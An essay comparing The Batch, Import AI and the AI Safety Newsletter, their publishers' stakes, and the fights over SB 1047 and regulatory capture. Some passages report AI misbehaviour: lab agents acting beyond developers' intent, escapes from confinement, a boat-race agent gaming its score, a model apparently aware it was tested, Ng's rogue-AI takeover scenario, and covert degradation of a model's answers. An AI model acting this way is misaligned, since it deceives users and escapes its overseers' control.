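# The Batch, Import AI and the AI Safety Newsletter compared

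## Who publishes the three newsletters and who reads them

The Batch, Import AI and the AI Safety Newsletter are email newsletters about artificial intelligence. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company founded by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, publishes The Batch. Jack Clark, a former journalist who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, writes Import AI. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, publishes the AI Safety Newsletter. All three report on new models, research and policy, but their publishers disagree sharply about how dangerous the technology is.

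That disagreement centres on two possibilities. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' intent in ways people cannot stop or correct. In September 2026 Ng told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science", as Constantin reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026). A month later Clark told economists, bankers and policymakers at an International Monetary Fund (IMF) meeting that "the singularity is here". He meant that AI had begun to speed up science as a whole, with great wealth and potentially great peril to follow. Clark (2026) reprinted the speech in *Import AI 477*. The Center for AI Safety treats extinction as a risk that governments should act on now and campaigns for laws to that end.

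### What a typical issue looks like

The Batch is free and weekly. In about March 2026, *The Batch Newsletter*, the archive page on DeepLearning.AI's site, listed 361 posts. At one a week, the first issue would date from 2019. Issues usually open with a signed letter from Ng that begins "Dear friends", followed by an advertisement headed "A message from DeepLearning.AI" and then several news items by the staff.

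Each news item is divided into "What's new", "How it works", sometimes "Yes, but", then "Why it matters" and "We're thinking". The last section is opinion, so a reader who skips Ng's letter still gets the newsletter's editorial views. In a November 2026 issue, *Jensen Huang's Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's IPO*, Ng's letter praised Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The staff item below it described the scandal behind the resignation at length, and under "We're thinking" the staff called American efforts to keep advanced chips out of China ineffective and counterproductive.

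The letter and the news in The Batch can also differ on the same subject. In *Halloween 2026* (2026), part of an annual series on AI fears, Ng's short letter described fear-mongering as an old tactic for winning publicity or swaying investors and politicians. The first staff item then reported in detail that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) under test at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had acted beyond their developers' intent. Anyone who quotes The Batch on AI risk therefore has to specify whether the quote comes from the letter or the news.

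Most of Ng's letters are about subjects other than catastrophe. Judging by their opening lines, three of the fifteen newest in that archive were about jobs, three announced a new tool or course, one attacked what he calls "the anti-AI coalition", and one discussed the opposition to data centres.

Jack Clark writes *Import AI* alone. On its introductory page, he says he aims to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people. The newsletter is free to read, and paying subscribers can comment and see some essays early. Frontier Voices' *Jack Clark*, a profile that an AI system wrote from archived statements, dates the newsletter to 2016. That date fits the issue numbers, since a weekly that started then and took a few weeks off each year would have reached about issue 476 by October 2026, as *Import AI* did.

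*Import AI 482* follows Clark's usual pattern. Each of its four items summarises a paper, a dataset or a company launch, often in its creators' own words, and then gives Clark's view under the label "Why this matters". The first covers AscendGYM, a Chinese benchmark that tests how well AI models can speed up the low-level code that runs on Huawei's chips. Under "Why this matters", Clark presents this narrow engineering subject as a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and as a possible way round American export controls.

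Clark builds much of Import AI's case about risk this way, one paragraph at a time, from papers that few readers will open. In *Import AI 476*, Clark (2026) discussed a test of "research taste", the ability to design good experiments and interpret the results. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline, and Clark wrote that full recursive self-improvement in 2027 now looked more likely. He also plays down some work. In issue 482, he suspected that armies would find a dataset for spotting drones in flight "pretty irrelevant".

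Many issues of Import AI end with a short piece of fiction called "Tech Tales". The one in issue 482 is set in 2033, when machines may use only those inventions that humans can explain. Human experts walk through buildings designed to teach them machine science, and begin to suspect that the buildings are teaching them to think like machines. The first inspiration Clark lists below the story is "The singularity which has already begun". The stories are therefore part of the newsletter's argument, though readers can't check them like forecasts.

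The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* is the youngest of the three, with posts going back to 2023. Staff shared the early issues on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. The newsletter began as a weekly, but by the second half of 2026 it came out about every two weeks, credited to Laura Hiscott, the Center's director Dan Hendrycks, and the Center itself. It is free, and its standing introduction includes the line "No technical background required."

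Each issue of the AI Safety Newsletter has a lead story and about two shorter ones. Of the twelve lead headlines between June and November 2026, about a third were about governments and elections, a third about cyberattacks and AI systems that had escaped their developers' confinement, and a third about AI companies. Benchmark summaries, a staple of Import AI, seldom make the headline. The Center for AI Safety directs readers to a separate publication by Hendrycks, the ML Safety Newsletter, for technical research.

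### How many people read them

DeepLearning.AI appears not to have published a subscriber count for The Batch. *Sign up for Data Points*, a post promoting a sister newsletter, calls The Batch "the AI newsletter with the most subscribers in the world". *Stay Ahead in AI*, another post on the company's forum, invites people to join "millions of deep learners" who rely on it. "Millions" might refer to students rather than newsletter readers, since the company says in *Become a DeepLearning.AI Member* that over 7 million people have taken its courses.

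Import AI has two readership figures, and neither is both current and first-hand. Clark gives 70,000 readers a week on his personal website. The page is undated, but it mentions committee work that ended in 2024 and a job title he gave up in March 2026, so the figure dates from between the two. The machine-written profile lists over 114,000 subscribers and cites no source. Growth on that scale is plausible because public interest in AI rose so fast in this period, but the higher figure still needs confirmation from Clark or from Substack, which hosts the newsletter.

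| Newsletter | Figure | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Batch | No number; "most subscribers in the world" | DeepLearning.AI, *Sign up for Data Points* | Undated |
| Import AI | 70,000 readers a week | Clark, personal website | Undated; between 2024 and March 2026 |
| Import AI | Over 114,000 subscribers, unconfirmed | Frontier Voices, machine-written | March 2026 or later |
| AI Safety Newsletter | Over 23,000 subscribers | AI Safety Newsletter, sign-up page | Undated |

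The Batch probably has the most readers, followed by Import AI and then the AI Safety Newsletter. The size of the gaps is unknown because one publisher counts readers, another counts subscribers and the third gives no count. Substack likes are weak evidence of readership, but they allow a rough comparison of the two smaller newsletters. Issues 476 and 477 of Import AI drew just under 90 likes each, while the AI Safety Newsletter averaged about 35 over its twelve issues from June to November 2026. That ratio, between two and three to one, is closer to the ratio implied by Clark's older figure than to the one implied by the profile's figure.

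For a policy debate, who the readers are matters at least as much as how many there are. On another of its listing pages, *The Batch Newsletter*, DeepLearning.AI names its intended readers as "engineers, executives, and enthusiasts". The Center for AI Safety writes for a general audience. Clark names no profession, but a reader who does not know what a chip kernel is will struggle with parts of Import AI. None of the totals shows how many legislators, officials or their staff subscribe. A newsletter with 23,000 subscribers could influence a bill more than one with a million if its readers include forty aides on the relevant committees.

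### What the publishers stand to gain

Ng helped start Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and the course company Coursera. Besides DeepLearning.AI, he runs AI Fund, which starts and invests in AI companies. In April 2024 Amazon announced that he had joined its board. His businesses do better when many people build products with AI and when good models are cheap. They benefit from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Rules that made developers cautious about releasing such models would hurt his businesses.

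Ng also joined the board of Amazon, a large shareholder in Anthropic, whose warnings he disputes. Amazon and Google together held Anthropic shares worth about $316 billion in November 2026, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Ng's financial interests therefore do not all align with his opinions, and he may well have held those opinions without any of these interests.

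Readers of The Batch can easily see that its publisher sells courses, because the advertisements carry the company's name. Ng's other business ties are less visible. In the issue of 18 September 2026, The Batch's *Who's Responsible for Irresponsible AI?* (2026), Ng blamed a surge of public fear on what looked to him like "a well orchestrated PR campaign". He listed motives for stoking fear, including regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves. The letter mentions neither AI Fund nor Amazon, and an advertisement for DeepLearning.AI's app follows it. This doesn't affect whether Ng is right about the risk, but readers who want to consider his own motives have to look elsewhere for the facts.

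Clark has by far the largest financial interest. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Clark, held between 237 million and 241 million shares after the company went public on 19 November 2026, worth about $20 billion at the next day's price. Each had also sold shares worth about $280 million in the offering. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the share sale, states that a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on most matters, though a separate trust elects the majority of the board.

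All seven have pledged 80% of their shares to charity. Lake notes in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (2026) that the pledge is revocable and not legally binding. Lake also reports that since March 2026 Clark has been Anthropic's head of public benefit and has led the Anthropic Institute, which publishes the company's evidence on how powerful AI will affect jobs, security and society. Clark's job therefore involves explaining AI to the public, as his weekly newsletter does.

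Clark says on Import AI's introductory page that he co-founded Anthropic. In issue 477 he described himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people causing it, and said he wanted to be clear about his "own culpability". But he doesn't disclose his connection to Anthropic every time he writes about the company. Issue 482 reports two tests in which Anthropic's models came first or shared the lead, and the web edition doesn't mention his connection. Long-time readers already know about it, but someone who is forwarded a single issue may not. Critics who question Clark's and Anthropic's motives have emphasized the overlap between his two roles.

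The Center for AI Safety promotes a cause and doesn't sell models or courses. Its donors fund it because they think catastrophic AI risk is real and neglected. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early donor. A finding that the risk was small would weaken the organisation's reason to exist. Its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Hendrycks has also advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, on safety for a symbolic salary of one dollar.

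The Center's name is in the byline of every recent issue, but a newcomer may not realise that the Center sometimes makes the news it reports. The lead story of 24 November 2026 was headlined "Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public", and the Center had itself organised a public statement accusing Anthropic of not being a safe AI company. All three newsletters have publishers with a stake in the subject, so we can't tell which one describes the risk correctly just by noting that its publisher has a stake.

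### Other newsletters in the field

Several other newsletters compete for the same readers. Transformer, a weekly by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, opens with an argument and follows it with policy, lobbying and industry news. Its *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, for instance, criticised the head of Anthropic for proposing laws too weak for the dangers he describes. Zvi Mowshowitz writes very long close readings of primary documents. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concluded from the prospectus that recursive self-improvement, the running theme of Import AI, is also Anthropic's core business plan. Interconnects, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, covers mainly open-weight models and how developers train them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, sends a monthly update to more than 40,000 subscribers, a larger list than the AI Safety Newsletter's.

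### How to tell whether a newsletter had any influence

Reach is easier to establish than influence, partly because all three publishers also speak to people in power directly. Ng addressed a US Senate forum in December 2023, Clark lectures to finance officials, and the Center for AI Safety lobbies. If a senator repeats one of Ng's arguments, the senator may have heard it at the forum rather than read it in The Batch.

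It helps to separate a newsletter's publication of an argument from its influence on policy, using three levels. At the lowest, the newsletter published the argument and people could read it. At the second, there is a record of an official or lawmaker citing the argument, answering it or taking it up by name. At the third, there is a record that what the newsletter printed affected a decision, such as an amendment, a veto or an agency's order. Timing doesn't count as a record, so if a governor vetoes a bill a week after The Batch publishes a letter opposing it, the letter stays at the lowest level until someone can show that the governor or his staff used it.

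Clark gave a lecture to the IMF, with policymakers in the audience, and told subscribers that such speeches "draw heavily from the newsletter". His remark documents the use of Import AI in his speeches, but not what anyone in the audience did afterwards, so the lecture counts as publication to an unusually well-placed audience. This strict test will miss some real influence, such as when an aide rewrites a memo after reading Import AI and leaves no record of the connection, but a looser test would credit each newsletter with any decision its publisher liked, without evidence that the newsletter contributed to it.

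## California's SB 1047 and the dispute over extinction risk, 2023–2024

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it along with 375 scientists, academics and business leaders, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the computer scientists most responsible for modern neural networks.

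Ng responded in The Batch the following week with *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023). He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could threaten human survival, but that he respected some of the signatories and so felt obliged to keep an open mind. He promised to talk to people who were worried and report back.

### What Ng heard from people who were worried

Ng reported his findings in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, the letter that opened the Halloween issue of 25 October 2023. Some of the people he consulted feared that a malicious person would use AI to create a bioweapon. Others feared that an AI system would wipe people out inadvertently, much as humans have driven other species extinct without noticing. Ng named none of these people, so readers can't tell whether he heard the strongest case for extinction risk.

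Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He thought they amounted to saying that it could happen, and nobody can prove that something could never happen. He said he also couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find and destroy us. This is a fair objection to acting on a bare possibility, but the risk from AI may not be comparable to the risk from aliens, since several companies are spending billions of dollars to build machines that outperform people.

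Ng attributed concrete harms to the fear that AI could cause human extinction. He reported that school students taking courses from Kira Learning, a company in AI Fund's portfolio, were apprehensive about AI because they did not want to contribute to human extinction, though he did not say how many. He also warned that lobbyists for large companies, some of which would rather not compete with open-source software, were using the fear to argue for government licences for large models. Ng accepted that many worried people were sincere, but he said others gained from spreading fear: individuals through speaking fees, nonprofits through fundraising, and legislators through campaign contributions.

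When Ng repeated the charge against large companies in a newspaper interview that week, Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, as SiliconANGLE reported. Hinton's example counts against the idea that the fear originates with the companies, but not against Ng's narrower claim that some companies find the fear useful.

The staff items in the same issue of The Batch covered chatbots that give deadly advice, AI-assisted fraud, lawsuits over training data, and job losses, but not extinction.

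### The estimate of one in 10 million

On 6 December 2023 Ng joined a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios", and there he tried to replace the vagueness with arithmetic. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* he split an AI takeover that ends in extinction into three steps and guessed the chance of each over the next 100 years:

1. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
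2. Other leading AI systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
3. The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, for instance through nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplying the three gives 1 in 10 million per century, or one such extinction in about a billion years. Ng called the calculation "hypothetical" and conceded that some of its assumptions were debatable, but he believed the risk was vanishingly small regardless. Journalists have since quoted the figure without his caveats, as Constantin did when Ng criticized extinction warnings again in 2026.

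The multiplication works only if each number is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have already happened. This matters because if a top system has gone rogue through a flaw in how developers train such systems, its rivals may well share the flaw, and a system that intends to kill people has every reason to hide it. Putting each step at 1 in 10 gives 1 in 1,000, which is ten thousand times Ng's figure. Ng also cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on how people overestimate vivid, improbable disasters, but that explains the worry only if the disaster is improbable, which is the point in dispute.

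For the first step, Ng relied on how well existing models behaved. In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023), his letter the week after the forum, he described giving OpenAI's GPT-4 a function that would supposedly start a nuclear war. He then told it to reduce carbon emissions, adding that humans were their main cause. Over many attempts, GPT-4 never called the function and instead proposed measures such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

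The strongest reply is that the argument was about future systems, not GPT-4. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to be lethal by default, told the AI Insight Forum that coming general systems would be different in kind and that the usual approach would not work on them (*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, 2023). Yoshua Bengio stressed the speed of change, writing in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that the most advanced model in 2019 could not reliably count to ten.

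Six months later, Clark (2024) supplied a mechanism in *Import AI 375*, in response to an essay by Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech. Mueller had argued that people would surely notice a dangerous system and correct it in time. Clark replied that people doubted this because recursive self-improvement at machine speed might leave humans unable to keep up. Mueller also argued that a system could wipe people out only if it controlled machines or weapons in the physical world. Clark agreed, but said people feared a system that would copy itself across data centres, other infrastructure and physical equipment, and that nothing about the technology ruled this out. If Clark is right, Ng's second and third numbers may be far too low.

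None of these replies includes a better estimate than Ng's, and his request for explicit steps was reasonable. His estimate is best read as a list of points on which the two sides disagree.

Ng thought deliberate bioweapon attacks deserved more study, although he had seen no evidence that AI sped up the whole process. He argued that if AI helps with a step that takes 10% of the effort, at least 90% of the effort remains. That offers little reassurance if a terrorist group could not complete that step without AI. He asked the Senate to fund government scientists to quantify such risks. But he opposed judging a model's danger by the computing power used to train it, which he compared to regulating electric motors by horsepower. Two months later, a California state senator proposed regulating AI models on roughly that basis.

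### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. As introduced, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the bill text quoted in MultiState's *California’s Focus on AI Development*. By August, it applied only to models that also cost more than $100 million to develop. The bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it had its offices.

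SB 1047 would have required developers of the models it covered to adopt safety protocols, test for dangerous capabilities, report to the state and be able to shut down any model still under their control. Developers could have faced liability for catastrophic harm, such as damage of $500 million. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and put duties on cloud companies that rent out computing power for training.

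In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs it and helps to draft and promote it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In their *Letter to CA state leadership* (2024), Bengio, Hinton, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the bill the "bare minimum" and stressed that it had no licensing regime. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead.

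The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. On 15 August Wiener amended it heavily in response to industry advice, according to Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*. He dropped the penalty for perjury and a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The Assembly then passed the amended version by 48 to 16, and the Senate by 30 to 9.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and he wanted rules based on empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California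 could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz found this hard to reconcile with the veto, since the bill's main effect would have been to make developers write, publish and follow safety protocols.

### Ng's letters against the bill

Ng opposed SB 1047 in The Batch from about June 2024. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), he extended the motor comparison from his Senate statement. A motor is a technology, and a blender, a dialysis machine and a guided bomb are applications of it. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every bomb, they would shut down or build motors too weak to be useful, and people would lose their blenders and dialysis machines. Ng therefore wanted the state to regulate applications.

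The comparison works best for harms that arise from a particular product, such as a bad diagnosis by medical software. It works less well for the case the bill's supporters had in mind, where a general model has a dangerous ability before anyone builds a product on it. Ng observed in the letter that nobody knew how to stop people from removing an open model's safety training, and he took this as proof that developers could never comply. A supporter of the bill could take the same fact as a reason to test a model before its release, because nobody can recall the model afterwards.

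His second letter, in *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance* (2024), criticized the bill's drafting. He objected that developers would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, what harms a model might cause, when leading researchers did not know. A jury might decide years later that their precautions had not been "reasonable". The new regulator could change the thresholds for fine-tuned models, and large companies could lobby it. Open-source contributors without revenue could not afford the lawyers. These objections were more practical than the motor comparison, and the August amendments removed two of the provisions he had criticized.

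The same issue contains a staff item on Amazon's hiring from the start-up Adept, with a note disclosing that Ng sat on Amazon's board. Ng's letter has no such note, although Amazon had just invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which the bill would probably have covered.

After Newsom vetoed the bill, Ng wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024). He quoted Newsom's call for evidence and presented the veto as a win for science over science fiction. He left out the passages in which Newsom agreed that California had to act before a catastrophe.

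### Disclosure in the AI Safety Newsletter

The AI Safety Newsletter reported the bill in *AISN #31* (2024), two weeks after Wiener introduced it. The summary published with the audio edition presents the bill as a way to turn the companies' voluntary safety plans into law. It does not mention the sponsorship, though a summary that short would not normally include it.

In August, *AI Safety Newsletter #40* did tell readers that the bill "is cosponsored by CAIS Action Fund", but it did not explain that this was the lobbying arm of the newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety. Readers who knew the abbreviation would have understood the connection. One reader commented that they had thought people at the Center were involved and that the newsletter should perhaps make this clear.

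The issue described Andreessen Horowitz's objections but sided with Wiener, stating that he "rightly" saw many critics as misreading the bill. For example, it explained that the shutdown requirement stopped applying to an open-source model once it had left the developer's control. It also cited a poll, without naming the pollster, in which 82% of Californian voters supported the core provisions. It did not address Ng's distinction between technology and applications, which was probably the best-known objection among engineers.

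*AI Safety Newsletter #42*, published two days after the veto, disclosed the sponsorship in a separate bracketed sentence. Its short report quoted Newsom's reasons without rebutting them, but noted that two major Newsom donors with financial interests in AI companies had celebrated the veto.

### Import AI and Anthropic's amendments

Clark's newsletter was more sceptical of AI regulation in these months than his employer's reputation would suggest. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 371*, recommended an interview with Brian Chau, a campaigner who thought many of the policy ideas inspired by AI safety would probably do more harm than good. In issue 375, on 3 June, he looked back at OpenAI's 2019 decision, in which he had taken part, to withhold GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The misuse came much later and did less damage than he had expected. The cost of training such a model had fallen from perhaps $100,000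 to $500 at most, and Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls so fast.

Clark then wrote that he was "increasingly at odds" with proposals for licences, burdens on large open models and new state-level bureaucracies. He warned that governments rarely give back power and that some oversight schemes addressed risks that had not yet been quantified. He still wanted governments to monitor what AI could do. He did not name SB 1047 in that passage, but the state Senate had passed the bill, including its proposed Frontier Model Division, less than two weeks earlier. Later that month, in *Import AI 377*, he acknowledged that he often expressed uncertainty about policy in public and promised to set out a blunter position.

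Axios' *Anthropic weighs in on California AI bill* (2024) made Anthropic's own position public on 25 July. Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood but thought its aims worthy. It asked legislators to abolish the Frontier Model Division, delete the references to perjury and drop most penalties that applied before any harm had occurred. The first request was predictable from issue 375. After the amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

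### Ng on the psychology of doom

On 30 October 2024, a month after the veto, The Batch's Halloween issue opened with *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter by Ng on why well-informed people warn of extinction. He again listed incentives: burdening competitors, impressing investors, attracting attention, posing as a saviour, and selling compliance services. He alleged that a prominent backer of SB 1047, whom he did not name, had a conflict of interest involving the last of these. He also offered a psychological explanation, that people who are praised for a mild warning make a stronger one and then feel bound to stay consistent with what they have said. The same could happen to someone who is praised for dismissing the danger.

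Ng ended by admitting that motives are hard to guess and that policies should be judged on their merits. The history of SB 1047 partly supports that caution. If large developers stoke fear to obtain rules that hurt smaller rivals, they should have welcomed a bill that its supporters justified by that fear. Yet in June the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047* that no company that had called for regulation was defending the bill. A critic noted in *What is up with Anthropic’s public communications?* that Anthropic had joined TechNet, a trade group that opposed it. This weakens Ng's theory but does not refute it, because companies may still want other rules that would suit them better.

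### Whose arguments reached the governor

Several of Newsom's reasons had appeared in print before the veto.

| Newsom's position | Where a similar argument had appeared |
|---|---|
| Cost and computing power are a poor guide to danger | Ng's Senate statement |
| Rules should depend on how people use a system | Ng's Senate statement and his letters in The Batch |
| Rules need an empirical basis | Ng's Senate statement; Import AI 375, about oversight in general |
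| The state must act before a catastrophe | The scientists' letter, which AI Safety Newsletter 40 quoted in part |

The second row matches The Batch most closely. But Newsom mentioned neither Ng nor any newsletter, and his message contains nothing about open source, vague drafting or unpredictable juries, the subjects that took up most of Ng's second letter. He also feared that the rules would miss small models, which suggests wider regulation than Ng wanted. This evidence shows that The Batch published arguments resembling the governor's, but not that he or his staff took them from there.

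Ng had more direct routes to officials. He had spoken to senators in Washington, and he wrote in his second letter that a senior lawyer in the Californian government had told him the bill was hard to understand. After the bill was defeated, he thanked Fei-Fei Li and her Stanford institute for connecting with politicians, and the investor Martin Casado and others for organising opposition, without claiming that his own letters had defeated it.

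The other two publishers' documented influence also came from outside their newsletters. The Center's Action Fund helped create the bill, and issue 31 appeared only after Wiener had introduced it. Anthropic asked in a letter for the removal of the Frontier Model Division and the perjury provisions. Wiener removed both, and Anthropic wrote that he had adopted many of its amendments. This recorded effect on a decision came from the company's letter, not from Import AI. Ng had attacked the same two provisions in July, but no comparable record connects his letter to the change.

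After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a working group that included Li. The report's recommendations mostly matched the policies he had rejected, apart from legal liability, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required large developers to publish and follow safety policies, and dropped SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

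## Anthropic and the charge of regulatory capture, 2025–2026

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Clark published an essay in Import AI about why the technology his company sells frightens him. The next day, a White House adviser accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that suited it. Ng had made similar charges against AI companies since 2023. By November 2026, the Center for AI Safety was also attacking Anthropic, for nearly the opposite reason.

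### Clark's essay and David Sacks's response

Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he wrote, people who turn on the light find a real creature, and many of them would rather believe it is a pile of clothes. He first gave the text as a talk at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, then published it in issue 431 on 13 October 2025.

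Clark supported the metaphor by pointing to the previous decade, when adding computing power repeatedly produced abilities that nobody had designed. He saw no technical obstacle to more of the same, so he expected developers to go on building systems they did not fully understand. Such systems can pursue the wrong goal. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, described an AI agent that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. It drove in circles instead, repeatedly setting the boat on fire, because this earned more points than finishing. Clark thought a chatbot trained to be helpful posed the same problem. He also said that AI systems had begun to write parts of the code for their successors, though they were not yet improving themselves.

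The boat shows that a trained system can pursue a high score at the expense of the purpose behind it, but it is much weaker evidence of a catastrophe. Clark and Amodei published the recording years before Anthropic existed. Clark's essay gave no probability of a catastrophe and no account of how one would unfold, so it would not have satisfied Ng, who had complained in 2023 that such warnings were vague. Clark also reported that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, more often behaved as if it knew it was a tool, but readers had to rely on Anthropic's own tests for this.

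His policy request was modest. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor their services for harm to children and mental health, and publish details about misaligned systems. He did not ask for licences or limits on open-weight models. But he also expected "some crisis", and observed that a public crisis makes it easier for policymakers to justify more ambitious measures. Anyone who already suspected Anthropic of using fear to get laws passed would have noticed that passage.

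David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, responded on X on 14 October by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blaming it for a rush of state laws that was hurting start-ups. He was still making the charge in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) summarised the reasoning: Anthropic frightens the government into strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which then eliminate start-ups and open-source competitors.

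The quarrel was part of a larger fight over preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Ng wrote in The Batch that he was disappointed to lose the ban. The AI Safety Newsletter, published by the Center for AI Safety, reported that winter that the idea had returned, in *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*. The center's lobbying arm had co-sponsored SB 1047.

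Clark told Bloomberg that he found Sacks's attack perplexing, and he replied on X that simple rules would help start-ups if they exempted small companies. In a company statement on 21 October, Amodei pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also said he preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws.

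This is a good answer about start-ups but a weaker one about open-weight models, because some companies that release them, such as Meta and Alibaba, are far above any such threshold.

Sacks's post was also an official's response to an essay Clark had published in Import AI. None of the three newsletters drew such a response over SB 1047. But Sacks was replying to Clark's X post about the essay, so the newsletter may have had little to do with his seeing it.

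### Clark on why such warnings sound crazy

Clark had explained the distrust himself about six months earlier. In the essay that opens issue 410 (*Eschatological AI Policy; Virology weapon test; $50m for distributed training*), he asked readers to imagine a senior policymaker who is already dealing with a war in Europe, rising prices, tension with China and several terrorist plots. A worried young person with a PhD then arrives and says that something like a god is coming in two years and may kill everyone. Clark wrote that people who believe this often don't realise how crazy they sound.

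The policymaker then hears from experts who think AI is hype, others who think it is important but that government should leave it alone, and others who expect it to kill everyone. Every available measure has drawbacks. Export controls anger a large industry, and new government institutes take staff and money from other work. If the policymaker negotiates voluntary commitments, the companies will have more people and better information, and critics will call any agreement a sign of capture. On legislation, Clark wrote that companies usually either fight a bill or help with it while trying to "bend the rules to be as advantageous to them as possible".

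He made no exception for Anthropic. Clark and Sacks therefore agree that AI companies try to shape rules in their own favour, but disagree about whether the warnings are meant to do that. Events are unlikely to settle this soon because, as Clark noted, a policymaker who prevents a catastrophe has no visible result to point to. A decade without a catastrophe would also be consistent with sincere, cynical or mistaken warnings.

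One solution is to use evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the company. For example, the same issue of Import AI describes a virology test built by researchers from several institutions, including the Center for AI Safety. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Answering hard questions is very different from making a virus, but an official can assess this result without deciding whether Clark is sincere.

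### The restriction of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the model was offline four days later. According to Montti (2026), in *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections*, Anthropic suspended the model after the US government issued an export control directive, but disputed the security concerns.

That month, Ng (2026) explained in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that the Commerce Department's order required a licence for any foreign national to use the model, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic responded by cutting off every user worldwide.

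Ng first criticized Anthropic, however. He accepted its limits on using Fable 5 for hacking or bioweapons, but objected that it also restricted developers from using the model to build competing language models. He asked readers to imagine Google barring people from using its search engine to research rival search engines. Anthropic had at first secretly weakened the model's answers for users it detected building competing models, but after a backlash it agreed to tell them. Ng concluded that Anthropic had "used 'safety' arguments to hinder potential competitors".

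OpenAI has a similar restriction, which forbids customers to use its models' output to develop rivals. The secret weakening was worse, because researchers, including those who study safety, will draw false conclusions from a model's answers if they don't know it has been weakened.

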